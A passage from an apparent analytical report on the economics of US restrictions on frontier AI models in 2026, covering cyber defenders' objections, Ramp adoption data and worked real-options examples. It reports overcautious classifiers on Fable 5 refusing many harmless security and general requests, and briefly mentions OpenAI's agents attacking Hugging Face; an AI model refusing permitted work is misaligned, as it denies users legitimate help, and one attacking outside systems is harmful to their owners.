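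Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may warrant export restrictions, wanted such decisions to follow clear rules and consistent standards. The June order was inconsistent because it left out OpenAI's Daybreak, a security product that finds and repairs flaws in a similar way.

### What defenders lose

Stamos organised an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls. It appeared on June 14, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that AI had been producing working attack code at superhuman levels since the previous year. Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that a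 restriction creates an imbalance because policy binds defenders but not attackers.

The imbalance is real, but the letter's own arguments imply that it was limited in this case. If other models are nearly as good, attackers gain little from Fable 5, but defenders also lose little when they can't use it. The signatories also complained that Fable 5 refused so many basic security tasks that it became a joke among professionals on launch day. Those professionals can't have come to depend within three days on a tool that refused much of their work. The partners using Mythos 5 lost more, because their version was meant for security work.

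The harm could be greater in the long term. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". If developers believe that, they will build models that refuse to look for flaws, and defenders will have to use weaker or foreign tools for as long as the policy lasts. No published figures show how many flaws went unrepaired because of the June controls, so neither side can show whether the restriction prevented more harm than it caused.

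The need for capable defensive tools has grown since then. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies called for defence against AI-enabled hacking to become "an immediate leadership priority", after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*, 2026). After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, which few security teams could do by hand. Such test results strengthen the case for getting a model to defenders quickly as well as for keeping it from attackers.

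### The price of stricter safeguards

A government that doesn't want to withdraw a model can press its developer to strengthen the safeguards, as happened with Fable 5. This spares customers a shutdown, but a classifier that catches more dangerous requests usually blocks more harmless ones too.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes authorised break-in tests by security professionals. They are supposed to allow "benign" work, such as debugging. The fourth group, "low-risk dual use", includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic doesn't consider this group very worrying but still blocks a large fraction of it. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

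The margin works because a request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who slightly disguises a dangerous request will probably still fail. But harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a small error rate affects many people. Suppose a million people ask a model about code and 100 of them have criminal aims. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests will turn away about 10,000 honest users to stop at most 100 criminals. If the developer widens the margin to catch a few more criminals and the error rate rises to 3%, the classifier will turn away another 20,000 honest users.

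Users noticed false alarms from the start, including outside computer security. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, in Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Fable 5 at first handed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model, though it soon began to answer normally. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The classifier that Anthropic added in June to get the model back caused more of these false alarms, including for programmers with no interest in hacking.

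In biology, a wrongly blocked request can delay medical research. Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that the skills that could help a researcher develop a treatment could also help someone make a biological weapon. The company was refining its classifiers to block fewer legitimate questions and planned to give trusted researchers separate access.

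## How does uncertain access change a company's decision to adopt AI?

Uncertain access makes a company less willing to spend money on adopting a new AI model if losing access would waste the investment. A small risk of withdrawal will rarely stop a profitable project, but a moderate risk can justify postponing it or paying for a way to move it to another model. The decision depends largely on how long a withdrawal would last and how much of the work the company could reuse.

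### The claim that restrictions slow adoption

Companies adopt AI by rebuilding parts of their business around it, which includes writing software, retraining staff and making promises to customers. Critics of the June 2026 restrictions argue that few companies will do this if an official can cut off access to the model overnight.

Indian founders argued most forcefully against depending on AI that they could lose access to. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, said the shutdown of Fable 5 had broken an assumption behind two decades of digital globalisation, that the best technology "stays available to anyone who licenses it". He advised companies never to let a capability they can't control become "load-bearing", according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho,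 asked why Indians should pay "people who don't even want to sell to you".

Some Americans had the same worry. Arthur Rothrock, chief executive of Legion LegalTech, told Business Standard that he sued over the order because of the precedent, and asked who was to say the government couldn't do this "against another company, like OpenAI". *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from AI Village, which runs AI hacking events at the DEF CON security conference, argues on behalf of independent and open-source developers. Many of them rely on AI coding agents to keep up with newly reported flaws, and many are not US citizens.

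People who disagree about regulation in general also support the claim. David Sacks believes any federal regulation will delay the benefits of AI, according to Fortune (2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, objected instead to the lack of preparation. In late June he described "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" that would soon hurt companies' profits, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

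Most of these people sell AI products or wanted the policy changed, and some of them overstated their case. Khan's moratorium ended within two weeks, when Fable 5 returned and GPT-5.6 went on general release. Tandon said hundreds of millions of people already "ran in production" on Fable 5, but it had been on sale for three days. Their argument still deserves an answer because it is mainly about what companies will do next time.

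### Losing a model, waiting for one, and not knowing which

Government restrictions can make a company lose a model it already uses, wait longer for one it wants, or plan without knowing whether either will happen. Each harms the company differently, though critics tend to treat every restriction as the same kind of harm.

Hamilton Mann, who heads the Artificial Integrity Institute, says losing a model is worse than never having had it. Most export controls set limits in advance, so a chipmaker that can't sell a product to a certain country can plan around the limit. A company that loses a model after training its staff on it and building it into its products has no chance to plan. Mann compares such a company to a manufacturer whose supplier suddenly stops deliveries, according to TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks*.

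The more a company uses a model, the more disruptive it is to lose access. Akshat Jain, founder of the property technology startup Stay, called it "a blessing in disguise" that the ban came after only three days. He told Mint (*Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*) that after a month, people would have assigned budgets and built teams around the model. Suvrankar Datta's research group at Ashoka University had been about to test Fable 5 on its own medical benchmarks, so it lost only a planned test and went back to Claude Opus 4.8.

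The research firm Forrester thought the suspension did little damage to large companies because most had not yet built anything significant on Fable 5. But Forrester's *Total Recall* warns that the next suspension may come later in a model's life. It adds that a company can be exposed without knowing it, because the software it buys may depend on a frontier model. A suspension could disable the customer-service tool of a firm that has never had an Anthropic account.

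A company that waits for a delayed model loses some of the benefit but none of its investment, because it hasn't built anything yet. The blogger thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, considers the first few weeks of a government review mostly "free", since developers need that time for other launch work anyway. He adds that a review slows releases but not research, so customers stay the same distance behind with each new model. Waiting still hurts some companies more than others. Hayes and colleagues note that a small company waiting for a security fix may have to take engineers off other work to build a temporary solution.

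A delay is more serious if only some companies face it. Aryan Grover, who runs the Indian legal technology startup VetoAI, expected the US government to restore Fable 5 only for Americans. His team would then have had to compete with American teams that had a better model. Fable 5 instead returned for everyone on July 1, but Mythos 5 returned to American organisations first.

Uncertainty about access can cost a company money even if the government never acts again. Recorded Future, a security company, notes in *The Shift* that it remains uncertain when officials might restrict access again. A cautious company may therefore hold back part of its budget, sign shorter contracts or keep a second supplier ready. Industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for clearer rules in case it responded with new controls, PYMNTS reports.

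### Why waiting can be worth money

Ben Bernanke showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) that the usual rule of investing when expected gains exceed the cost can fail if a company can't get its money back. Investing now brings in returns sooner, but waiting lets the company learn more before it commits.

Bernanke derived a "bad news principle" from this, which is that only the possibility of bad news gives a company a reason to wait. A company that waits can still invest if the news is good, but a company that has already invested can't escape bad news. The timing of an investment therefore depends on the size of the possible loss, not the size of the possible later gain.

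In their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare the chance to invest with a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy something later without any obligation to do so. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year, which sells for $200. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there forever. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, so waiting is the better choice even though building now is profitable on average.

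The argument depends on the cost being unrecoverable, but some spending on AI keeps its value. A company that loses access to a model loses the work of tuning instructions to that model, testing its answers and getting it through a security review, but it keeps the data it has cleaned up. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, says most large firms have so far only introduced chat tools. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, also require better data systems, tighter controls on who can see what, and new ways of working, according to Peregian Digital Hub's *Aaron Levie on enterprise AI in 2026* (2026). Much of that preparation would be useful with any model.

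Levie also argues that faster breakthroughs can slow adoption by making what came before obsolete. A company that puts off a project in 2026 may just be waiting for a better model, so it is hard to attribute any particular delay to access rules.

There is some evidence that policy uncertainty holds back investment. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built an index by counting articles in ten large American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation". When the index rose, companies in industries that depend heavily on government spending, such as defence and health care, cut investment and hiring more than other companies. In the economy as a whole, an unexpected rise as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 preceded a fall of about 6% in investment.

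The comparison between companies is stronger evidence than the figure for the whole economy, which does not prove that uncertainty caused the fall in investment. A weak economy could both discourage investment and lead newspapers to write more about uncertainty.

### A tariff that never came

Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão studied a case in which the threat of higher tariffs changed while the tariffs themselves barely did. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, its goods faced the same low American tariffs as goods from most other countries, but only under a status that the United States renewed each year. Congress repeatedly considered ending that status, which would have raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from about 4% to 31%, but never did. China's accession ended the annual renewals and left the actual tariffs almost unchanged.

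In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017), Handley and Limão found that Chinese exports to the United States grew faster after 2001 in the industries that had faced a larger threatened increase. The effect was stronger where starting to export involved high unrecoverable costs, as Bernanke's theory would predict. They estimated that removing the threat accounted for more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005.

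Their result is good evidence that a threat can deter investment even if nobody carries it out, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect on AI. An exporter deciding whether to enter the American market had to think many years ahead, whereas a company building on a frontier model may expect to replace it within a year. On the other hand, exporters could look up the exact tariff they would face, while AI customers have no schedule of what the government might do, or to which models.

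### A worked example

Suppose building on a new model costs a company $1.0 million. The project then brings in $0.12 million a month for 12 months, until a better model replaces the one it uses. It brings in $1.44 million in total, so the profit is $0.44 million.

Now suppose there is a probability *q* that the government withdraws the model for good after the third month. In that case the company gains only $0.36 million and loses $0.64 million overall. On average, in millions of dollars, building now is worth:

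0.44(1 − *q*) − 0.64*q* = 0.44 − 1.08*q*

This is positive when *q* is below about 0.41, so a company following the usual rule would accept a risk of up to about 41%.

The company could instead wait three months and build only if the model is still available. It would then have nine months of use left, worth $1.08 million, and make a profit of $0.08 million. If the government withdraws the model, the company will have spent nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $0.08(1 − *q*) million.

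Building now is better only if *q* is below 0.36. A company that builds at once earns $0.36 million in the first three months whatever happens afterwards. A company that waits gives up that income but avoids the risk, with probability *q*, of wasting $1.0 million. The later months don't affect the comparison, because both companies earn the same income in them if the model remains available. This is a simple case of Bernanke's bad news principle.

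When *q* is between 0.36 and 0.41, the company should wait even though building now would make money on average. At 0.38, building now is worth about $30,000 and waiting about $50,000. The range is narrow because the model is short-lived, so a company that waits three months gives up most of its profit. This suggests that companies building on fast-changing technology have less reason to wait than Dixit and Pindyck's factory owner, whose investment lasts forever.

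### Paying for a fallback

For an extra $0.1 million, the company can also design the project so that a second model, the fallback, can take over if the first becomes unavailable. Suppose the fallback is weaker and brings in only half as much, $0.06 million a month.

If the first model stays available, the company makes only $0.34 million because it has paid for a fallback it didn't need. If the government withdraws the model, the fallback earns $0.54 million over the remaining nine months, and the company loses $0.20 million in total instead of $0.64 million. The project's expected value is therefore 0.34 − 0.54*q* million dollars, where *q* is the probability of withdrawal.

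| Chance of withdrawal | Build now, no fallback | Build now, with fallback | Wait three months | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.44m | $0.34m | $0.08m | Build without a fallback |
| 10% | $0.33m | $0.29m | $0.07m | Build without a fallback |
| 30% | $0.12m | $0.18m | $0.06m | Build with a fallback |
| 50% | −$0.10m | $0.07m | $0.04m | Build with a fallback |
| 70% | −$0.32m | −$0.04m | $0.02m | Wait |

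The fallback is worth buying once *q* exceeds about 0.19, and building with it is better than waiting as long as *q* is below about 0.57. Without the fallback, the company would start waiting at 0.36. For a wide range of risks, then, uncertainty may change how a company adopts AI more than whether it does.

The fallback would not justify the project by itself, since it would bring in only $0.72 million over 12 months, less than the cost of building. It is useful because it recovers some of the money already spent.

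Several executives recommended something like this after June. Donna Wilczek of the invoicing software company Basware told TechTarget that a business must be able to carry on with "an alternate model". Chris Willis of the data company Domo said companies can easily swap models for routine tasks, but have a much harder time if they rely on a capability that only one model has. If the fallback in the example earned nothing, the company would again have to choose between building without insurance and waiting.

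A fallback also costs more than a second subscription. Forrester advises companies to test the fallback before they need it, and notes that models behave so differently that switching can require redesigning the software around them. If the extra cost in the example were $0.3 million instead of $0.1 million, the fallback would never be the best choice.

### An 18-day outage and a 30-day review

Neither of the government's main interventions in June was a permanent withdrawal. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If the company in the example lost its model for that long, it would miss 0.6 of a month's gain, or $72,000. Even if that loss were certain, the project would make about $370,000, far more than the company could make by waiting three months.

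A fallback would recover only half of the lost gain, $0.036 million, so at a price of $0.1 million it would be worth buying only if there were about three such outages a year. But if the company's own customers depended on the service, and an outage also cost it $0.2 million in refunds that a fallback would prevent, the fallback would be worth buying at any risk of an outage above roughly 42%.

These sums are based on a known outage length, but in June nobody knew how long the outage would last. Some companies might have started rebuilding on another model in the first week and still been unfinished when Fable 5 returned. An outage of the same length would have cost them less if its end date had been announced in advance.

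Suppose a review prevents anyone from building on a model for exactly 30 days. If the next model still arrives on its original date, the company loses a month of use and makes $0.32 million instead of $0.44 million. If every later release also slips by a month, as thezvi expects, the company still gets its full 12 months of use and makes the same profit a month later. It should go ahead in both cases. It has no reason to buy a fallback, and it can use the extra month to prepare its data and train its staff.

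A guaranteed one-month delay costs the company at most $0.12 million. A permanent withdrawal after month three costs $1.08 million, so an 11% chance of withdrawal has an expected cost of about $0.12 million. The company should prefer a review that delays release by a month if the review could remove a withdrawal risk greater than 11%. Mann's distinction between limits set in advance and withdrawal after adoption therefore affects the company's costs, and the comparison in this example is quite favourable to reviews.

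Real reviews are less tidy. The public may wait longer than 30 days, and a review doesn't rule out a later withdrawal.

### Which companies have most reason to hesitate?

The example's numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate *q* from a single shutdown. No American order has yet removed a frontier model permanently, which suggests the risk is small for most American customers. Foreign customers may reasonably think it is higher, since the June order named them and Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

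The share of its spending that a company could reuse with another model matters at least as much as the risk of losing access. If half of the $1.0 million in the example went on work that would be just as valuable with another model, waiting would avoid a loss of only $0.5 million, and the company should build now unless *q* exceeded 0.72. A hospital group cleaning up its patient records therefore has little reason to wait, while a startup whose whole product depends on one model's unusual skill has much more. Abhivardhan, of the Indian law and policy research firm Indic Pacific, told Mint that such a startup could collapse if it lost access. Mint also cites a report that places 47% of Indian AI startups at the "application layer", where companies typically build on models developed by others.

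For waiting to be worthwhile, the company also has to learn whether the model will stay available. In the example, it finds out after three months, but in reality the government could still withdraw the model in month six or month nine. A company that waits gains only $0.08 million, and an 11% chance of losing the model three months after it builds would cancel that gain. If the uncertainty is permanent, a company gains little by waiting and has to choose between building with a fallback and giving up on the project.

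Competition pushes companies to adopt sooner. Legion argued in its lawsuit that ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact", according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department*. If Legion is right about its market, a company that waits permanently loses customers as well as three months' income. Companies in that position will probably build early despite the risk. They will also be harmed most if the government withdraws the model, so rapid adoption does not show that uncertainty is harmless.

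### How restrictions could increase adoption

Some companies hold back from AI because they don't trust it, so rules that made it more trustworthy could increase adoption. The Business Times' *Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth* argues that businesses will not hand over their private data and decisions to models they distrust. Drawing on conversations with large companies across Asia, it finds that the main obstacle is now whether a company can use models safely, rather than what the models can do.

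A company choosing an AI model can't easily check how well the model's safeguards work. Used-car buyers have a similar problem. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof showed that buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay less for all of them, so owners of good cars stop selling them. A credible inspection can then make a market larger.

In the worked example, a one-month review would pay for itself if greater trust raised the monthly gain by about 9%, from $0.12 million to $0.131 million. That could happen, for example, if more of the company's customers agreed to give the model access to their records.

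An inspection can have this effect only if buyers learn the result, and they learn little from the American review because so much of it is secret. The Business Times also warns that slowing development would not be enough. It might give developers time to make models safer, but a chief executive deciding whether to connect an AI agent to the payroll would still need transparency and controls from the agent's supplier.

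Restrictions could also help adoption by preventing a disaster, which would benefit customers even if they never saw any test results. If criminals used a widely available model to shut down a country's banks, companies might abandon AI projects that had nothing to do with the attack, and governments might restrict every model. Nuclear power suffered a similar reaction after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, when Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months, although none of them had failed. Restricting one dangerous model early could spare the users of all the others from much broader restrictions later.

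A business deciding whether to use a model counts its own gains and losses, but not the damage that someone else's misuse of the same model might do to a hospital or a power company. A government has to count both. This is the best economic argument for acting quickly, and it applies even to companies that would rather take the risk.

The argument is also dangerously easy to make, because nobody can observe an attack that didn't happen. It holds only if the restriction makes a serious attack less likely. If Anthropic is right that other models could match what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, switching the model off probably prevented very little, and customers faced uncertainty without gaining much protection.

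Some of the strongest critics of the June order accept that governments may regulate models. AI Village says states have a right to do so and asks for a transparent process with technical advice. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some of the leading AI companies, told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process". With a published process, companies could estimate the risk of losing access before they spent money on adopting AI, though the number of restrictions might not fall.

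## Did adoption slow in 2026?

American businesses kept adopting AI through the June restrictions, though growth slowed for a couple of months afterwards. Anthropic, whose models the government had restricted, gained business customers in both June and July. Businesses made little use of Fable 5 after it returned, which is the best evidence that the restrictions did damage, but the model's high price and Anthropic's own rules on customer data could explain the low use even without the shutdown.

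### What the Ramp AI Index counts

The most detailed monthly figures come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software. Its AI Index draws on the payments of more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp (2026) counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays any amount for an AI product or service, so a bakery with one chatbot subscription counts as much as a bank that sends a model millions of documents.

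Ramp thinks its index underestimates adoption, because it misses free tools and employees who use personal accounts for work. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, adds that it also misses AI features built into other software. When the index first showed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company's big corporate deals were "not engagements where customers pay with a credit card", according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*. Ramp counts invoices as well as card payments, which answers part of the objection, but it misses companies that pay their bills some other way.

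Ramp's monthly adoption figures are not always directly comparable. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic in April, and its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) reported 41% for May. Most of that increase came from a new method that captures more corporate spending, and Ramp put the real gain at 2.5 points. Ramp also revises its figures as late transactions arrive. It first published 43.8% for Anthropic in August, then lowered this to 43.5% a month later.

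The table gives the figures as Ramp first published them, all on the newer method.

| Month (2026) | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change (points) | Businesses paying OpenAI | Change (points) | Access to new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% | −0.1 | No formal restrictions |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | −0.1 | Fable 5 on sale for three days, then offline |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | +0.2 | Fable 5 back on July 1, GPT-5.6 on general release July 9 |
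| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% | +0.1 | Both on sale |
| September | 43.8% | +0.2 | 40.6% | +1.1 | Both on sale |
| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% | 0.0 | Both on sale |

### Customer numbers during and after the shutdown

Anthropic gained 1.4 points in the month of the shutdown, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). The share of its main competitor, OpenAI, slipped slightly in June, which suggests that the order did not drive many customers from Anthropic to OpenAI.

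Anthropic still gained less in June than in May, so the shutdown may have put off some new customers. The index is poorly suited to detecting this. A firm that paid for Claude on June 1 and lost Fable 5 on June 12 still counts as a customer for June. With 41% of businesses paying Anthropic, losing 1% of those customers because of the order would have lowered its share by about 0.4 points, only a little more than Ramp's later revision of the August figure.

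Many firms also already had a second supplier. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52% of the businesses using Anthropic or OpenAI used both. A firm using both could have dropped Anthropic in June and still counted as an AI adopter.

Growth across all providers did slow, but mostly later. Based on the monthly changes in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, about 54.9% of businesses paid for some AI product in July. The share rose by only 0.4 points in August and 0.6 in September, compared with an average of one point a month over the year to September. Ramp suggests that the market may be near the top of its "S-curve", where most of the likely buyers have already bought. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the share then rose by a full point in October, to 56.8%, which complicates that explanation.

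The two slow months came after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had gone on general sale. The slowdown could have been a delayed reaction to the controls, since a company that became nervous in June might have cancelled a purchase planned for September. But if so, the effect had apparently ended by October, even though the government could still reimpose the controls.

Two smaller pieces of evidence point to a dip in spending in June. Slash, which also issues payment cards to businesses, compared its customers' spending in June and July. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (Slash, 2026) reports that Anthropic "retook the lead from OpenAI" in July, which implies that OpenAI was ahead in June. In Ramp's first published figures, the median AI-buying firm spent $11.38 per employee in May, $10.59 in June and $11.95 in July. Both patterns are consistent with the shutdown briefly reducing spending. However,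 the lead between two close competitors can change for many reasons, and a firm that spends $11 per employee was probably not using much of Anthropic's most expensive model.

### Money grew faster than customer numbers, then stalled

The adoption rate counts each business equally, but 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend with OpenAI and Anthropic. These are mainly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If a few hundred of them had cut their use of Claude in June, the adoption rate would hardly have changed.

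Anthropic's revenue gives a better view of these large customers. Harris and Cho report that its run rate, meaning a year's revenue at the current pace, was $14 billion in mid-February and passed $47 billion in May. By July it was $65 billion, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The run rate therefore grew by about $9 billion a month over the two months that included the shutdown, compared with about $11 billion a month in the spring.

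The slowdown looks much worse in percentage terms, with growth falling from about 50% a month to about 18%. Growth would probably have slowed anyway, because the earlier pace would have taken Anthropic past $100 billion by July.

The stall came in August and September. Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous three months, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is equivalent to about $67 billion a year, hardly more than the July run rate, which suggests that revenue grew little after July. The comparison is rough because the two figures may use different methods, but Ramp also found almost no growth in token spending in August and September.

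thezvi attributes the weak quarter to several things, including the popularity of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, disappointment with several Claude Opus models, the data rules on Fable 5 and possibly the season. The June shutdown is not on the list. OpenAI's revenue was meanwhile growing quickly. Its annualised revenue rose 35% between the start of July and late August, to over $40 billion, and the Financial Times credited the launch of GPT-5.6. A two-week period in which the government approved each customer evidently did not destroy demand for that model.

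Falling prices also make spending a poor guide to how much businesses use AI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Between late September and late October, firms in Ramp's token-tracking sample increased their token purchases by 37% but their spending by only 9%. A company whose AI bill was flat over the summer may well have increased its use of AI.

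Ramp's spending figures need particular caution because Ramp revises them so much. It first reported that the top 1% of firms spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July. After adding late transactions and more AI suppliers, it raised the figure by a third, to $9,873.

### Why did businesses use so little of Fable 5?

The clearest sign of trouble for Fable 5 is in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which covers July, the model's first month back on sale. Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model, made up 25% of the OpenAI tokens they bought and 23% of their spending on OpenAI's models. The figures come from firms that use Ramp's tool for managing token costs. These firms are somewhat more technical than Ramp's other customers, so Ramp thinks Fable 5's share was even lower among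 businesses in general.

Comparing Fable 5 with Sol is imperfect because Anthropic also sold its Opus models, which are one step below Fable 5 and still among the strongest available. Anthropic's customers were still buying powerful models, but mostly ones less powerful than Fable 5. In Ramp's breakdown of July spending on Anthropic's models, which Willison reproduced, Opus 4.8 led with 28.0% and Fable 5 had 8.0%. The ten Claude models listed add up to only 63%, so the percentages may be shares of a larger total. Opus and Fable models accounted for more than three quarters of spending on the listed models.

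Ramp blames the price of Fable 5, which was roughly $10 per million tokens, about twice that of Sol. It concludes that the extra performance was not worth the difference to most businesses. Ramp's data on each model's share of tokens and spending support this. If Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic tokens and 11.4% of the spending, its tokens cost on average about twice as much as those of Anthropic's other models. By the same calculation, Sol cost about 10% less per token than OpenAI's other models. These are averages over different kinds of work, so the change in an individual customer's bill after moving up to either model could have been quite different.

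But Ramp has shown only that an expensive model sold poorly, and several other things about Fable 5 could have put buyers off.

One was the rule that let Anthropic keep customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic set this condition of sale itself, and it was in force at the launch on June 9, so it was not one of the government's terms for the model's return. Anthropic said the rule was necessary for "safety evaluation and abuse prevention", according to The Monexus (2026), a small news site that was highly critical of the company. Some large customers had paid for contracts under which their code and other confidential data never left their own systems. A law firm that has promised its clients not to let outsiders store their documents can't accept such a rule.

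The rule drew complaints before the government intervened. The AI Daily Brief's *Why Fable 5 is the most controversial AI release ever* lists it among the causes of a backlash from businesses and researchers, and Anthropic later discussed the problem in its share sale prospectus. Ramp's letter does not mention the rule, which leaves a gap in its explanation. If the rule kept many customers away, a price cut would have done little to win them back, and the low uptake would be mostly due to a safeguard that Anthropic chose for itself.

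Fable 5 blocks some harmless requests, which may also have reduced its share. Opus 4.8 answers them instead, so some requests that customers sent to Fable 5 may appear in the data as use of Opus.

Customers also had more alternatives by the end of July. Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, and OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Terra for much less than Sol. Some companies told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for all staff because they were good enough for most work. The frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September. That decline included Sol and Opus, which the government had not taken offline, so the June order does not explain it well.

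thezvi's *AI #175* reports a free week when Fable 5 returned. Spending figures would not include free use, so the July numbers may slightly understate how much people used the model.

The suspension interrupted companies that were just starting to test Fable 5, and some may have decided not to test it again in case it was withdrawn again. This is plausible, but no published figures show that it happened. The government had also held back Sol, yet businesses took it up readily. Losing a model after launch may harm its reputation more than a delay before launch, but Sol was also half the price of Fable 5 and did not need a month-long public argument about whether it was safe. On the available evidence, price and the retention rule explain Fable 5's weak start better than fear of another shutdown does.

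### Surveys, and businesses outside the United States

The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 19.8% said they had in the period ending May 3. This is far below Ramp's figure, mainly because the two cover different groups of businesses and measure different things. The Census sample includes many firms that would never use a spending platform like Ramp's. In December, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported Census figures that put the share at a quarter.

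The survey therefore also suggests that adoption grew through the year. It does not record which model a business uses, so it could easily miss a change that affected only frontier models. But it does help explain why the restrictions had little effect on the overall numbers. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* notes that most businesses without AI say it doesn't apply to what they do. A roofing company that sees no use for AI, for example, will not change its mind based on whether Fable 5 is available.

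Businesses outside the United States had the most reason to react, since Lutnick's order targeted foreign users, but the main measures of adoption barely cover them. Ramp and the Census Bureau both study American businesses. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, and nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI. However, the survey closed on June 8, four days before the order. McKinsey's next survey may show a change, though it could also have other causes.

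Anthropic knows where its customers are, so it could estimate how much revenue it lost abroad after June, which would be more informative than any of the American surveys. It gave a similar estimate when it stopped serving companies majority-owned by firms in China and other unsupported countries in September 2025. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*.

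### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks to their business. Anthropic's prospectus warns that another action like the June controls could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners and investors, whatever its outcome, Reuters reported. It also warns of "material revenue losses", but in reference to Trump's February ban on federal use of the company's models and the Pentagon's supply-chain label.

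These warnings show that Anthropic and its lawyers take the danger seriously, but not how great it is. Companies routinely list anything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a longer version of the Reuters report, notes that SpaceX gave a similar warning about its relations with government agencies. It describes Anthropic's warning as broader, because Anthropic says the government's opinion of the company could also affect its commercial customers.

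Anthropic's direct loss from government customers has been small so far. According to Fortune (2026), the Defense Department said in June that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. But government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. The dispute may even have helped Anthropic with the public. Harris and Cho note that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's February order. If the June order brought Anthropic similar attention, some of its new customers that month may have come because of the shutdown.

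Sudden restrictions are more dangerous for Anthropic than for an ordinary software company. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains. If customers stop sending requests, income falls almost immediately while those costs continue. The 18-day loss of one model barely tested this weakness because the model had been on sale for only three days. Losing the Opus models for the same period would have been a much more serious test.

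In June, the forecasting company FutureSearch expected the ban to affect Anthropic's share sale through disclosure rather than demand. It lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by May 21, 2027 from about 88% to about 78%, because it thought the Securities and Exchange Commission would want to examine the risk closely. The government lifted the ban soon afterwards, which removed much of the reason for a delay.

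### A comparison that could separate the effect

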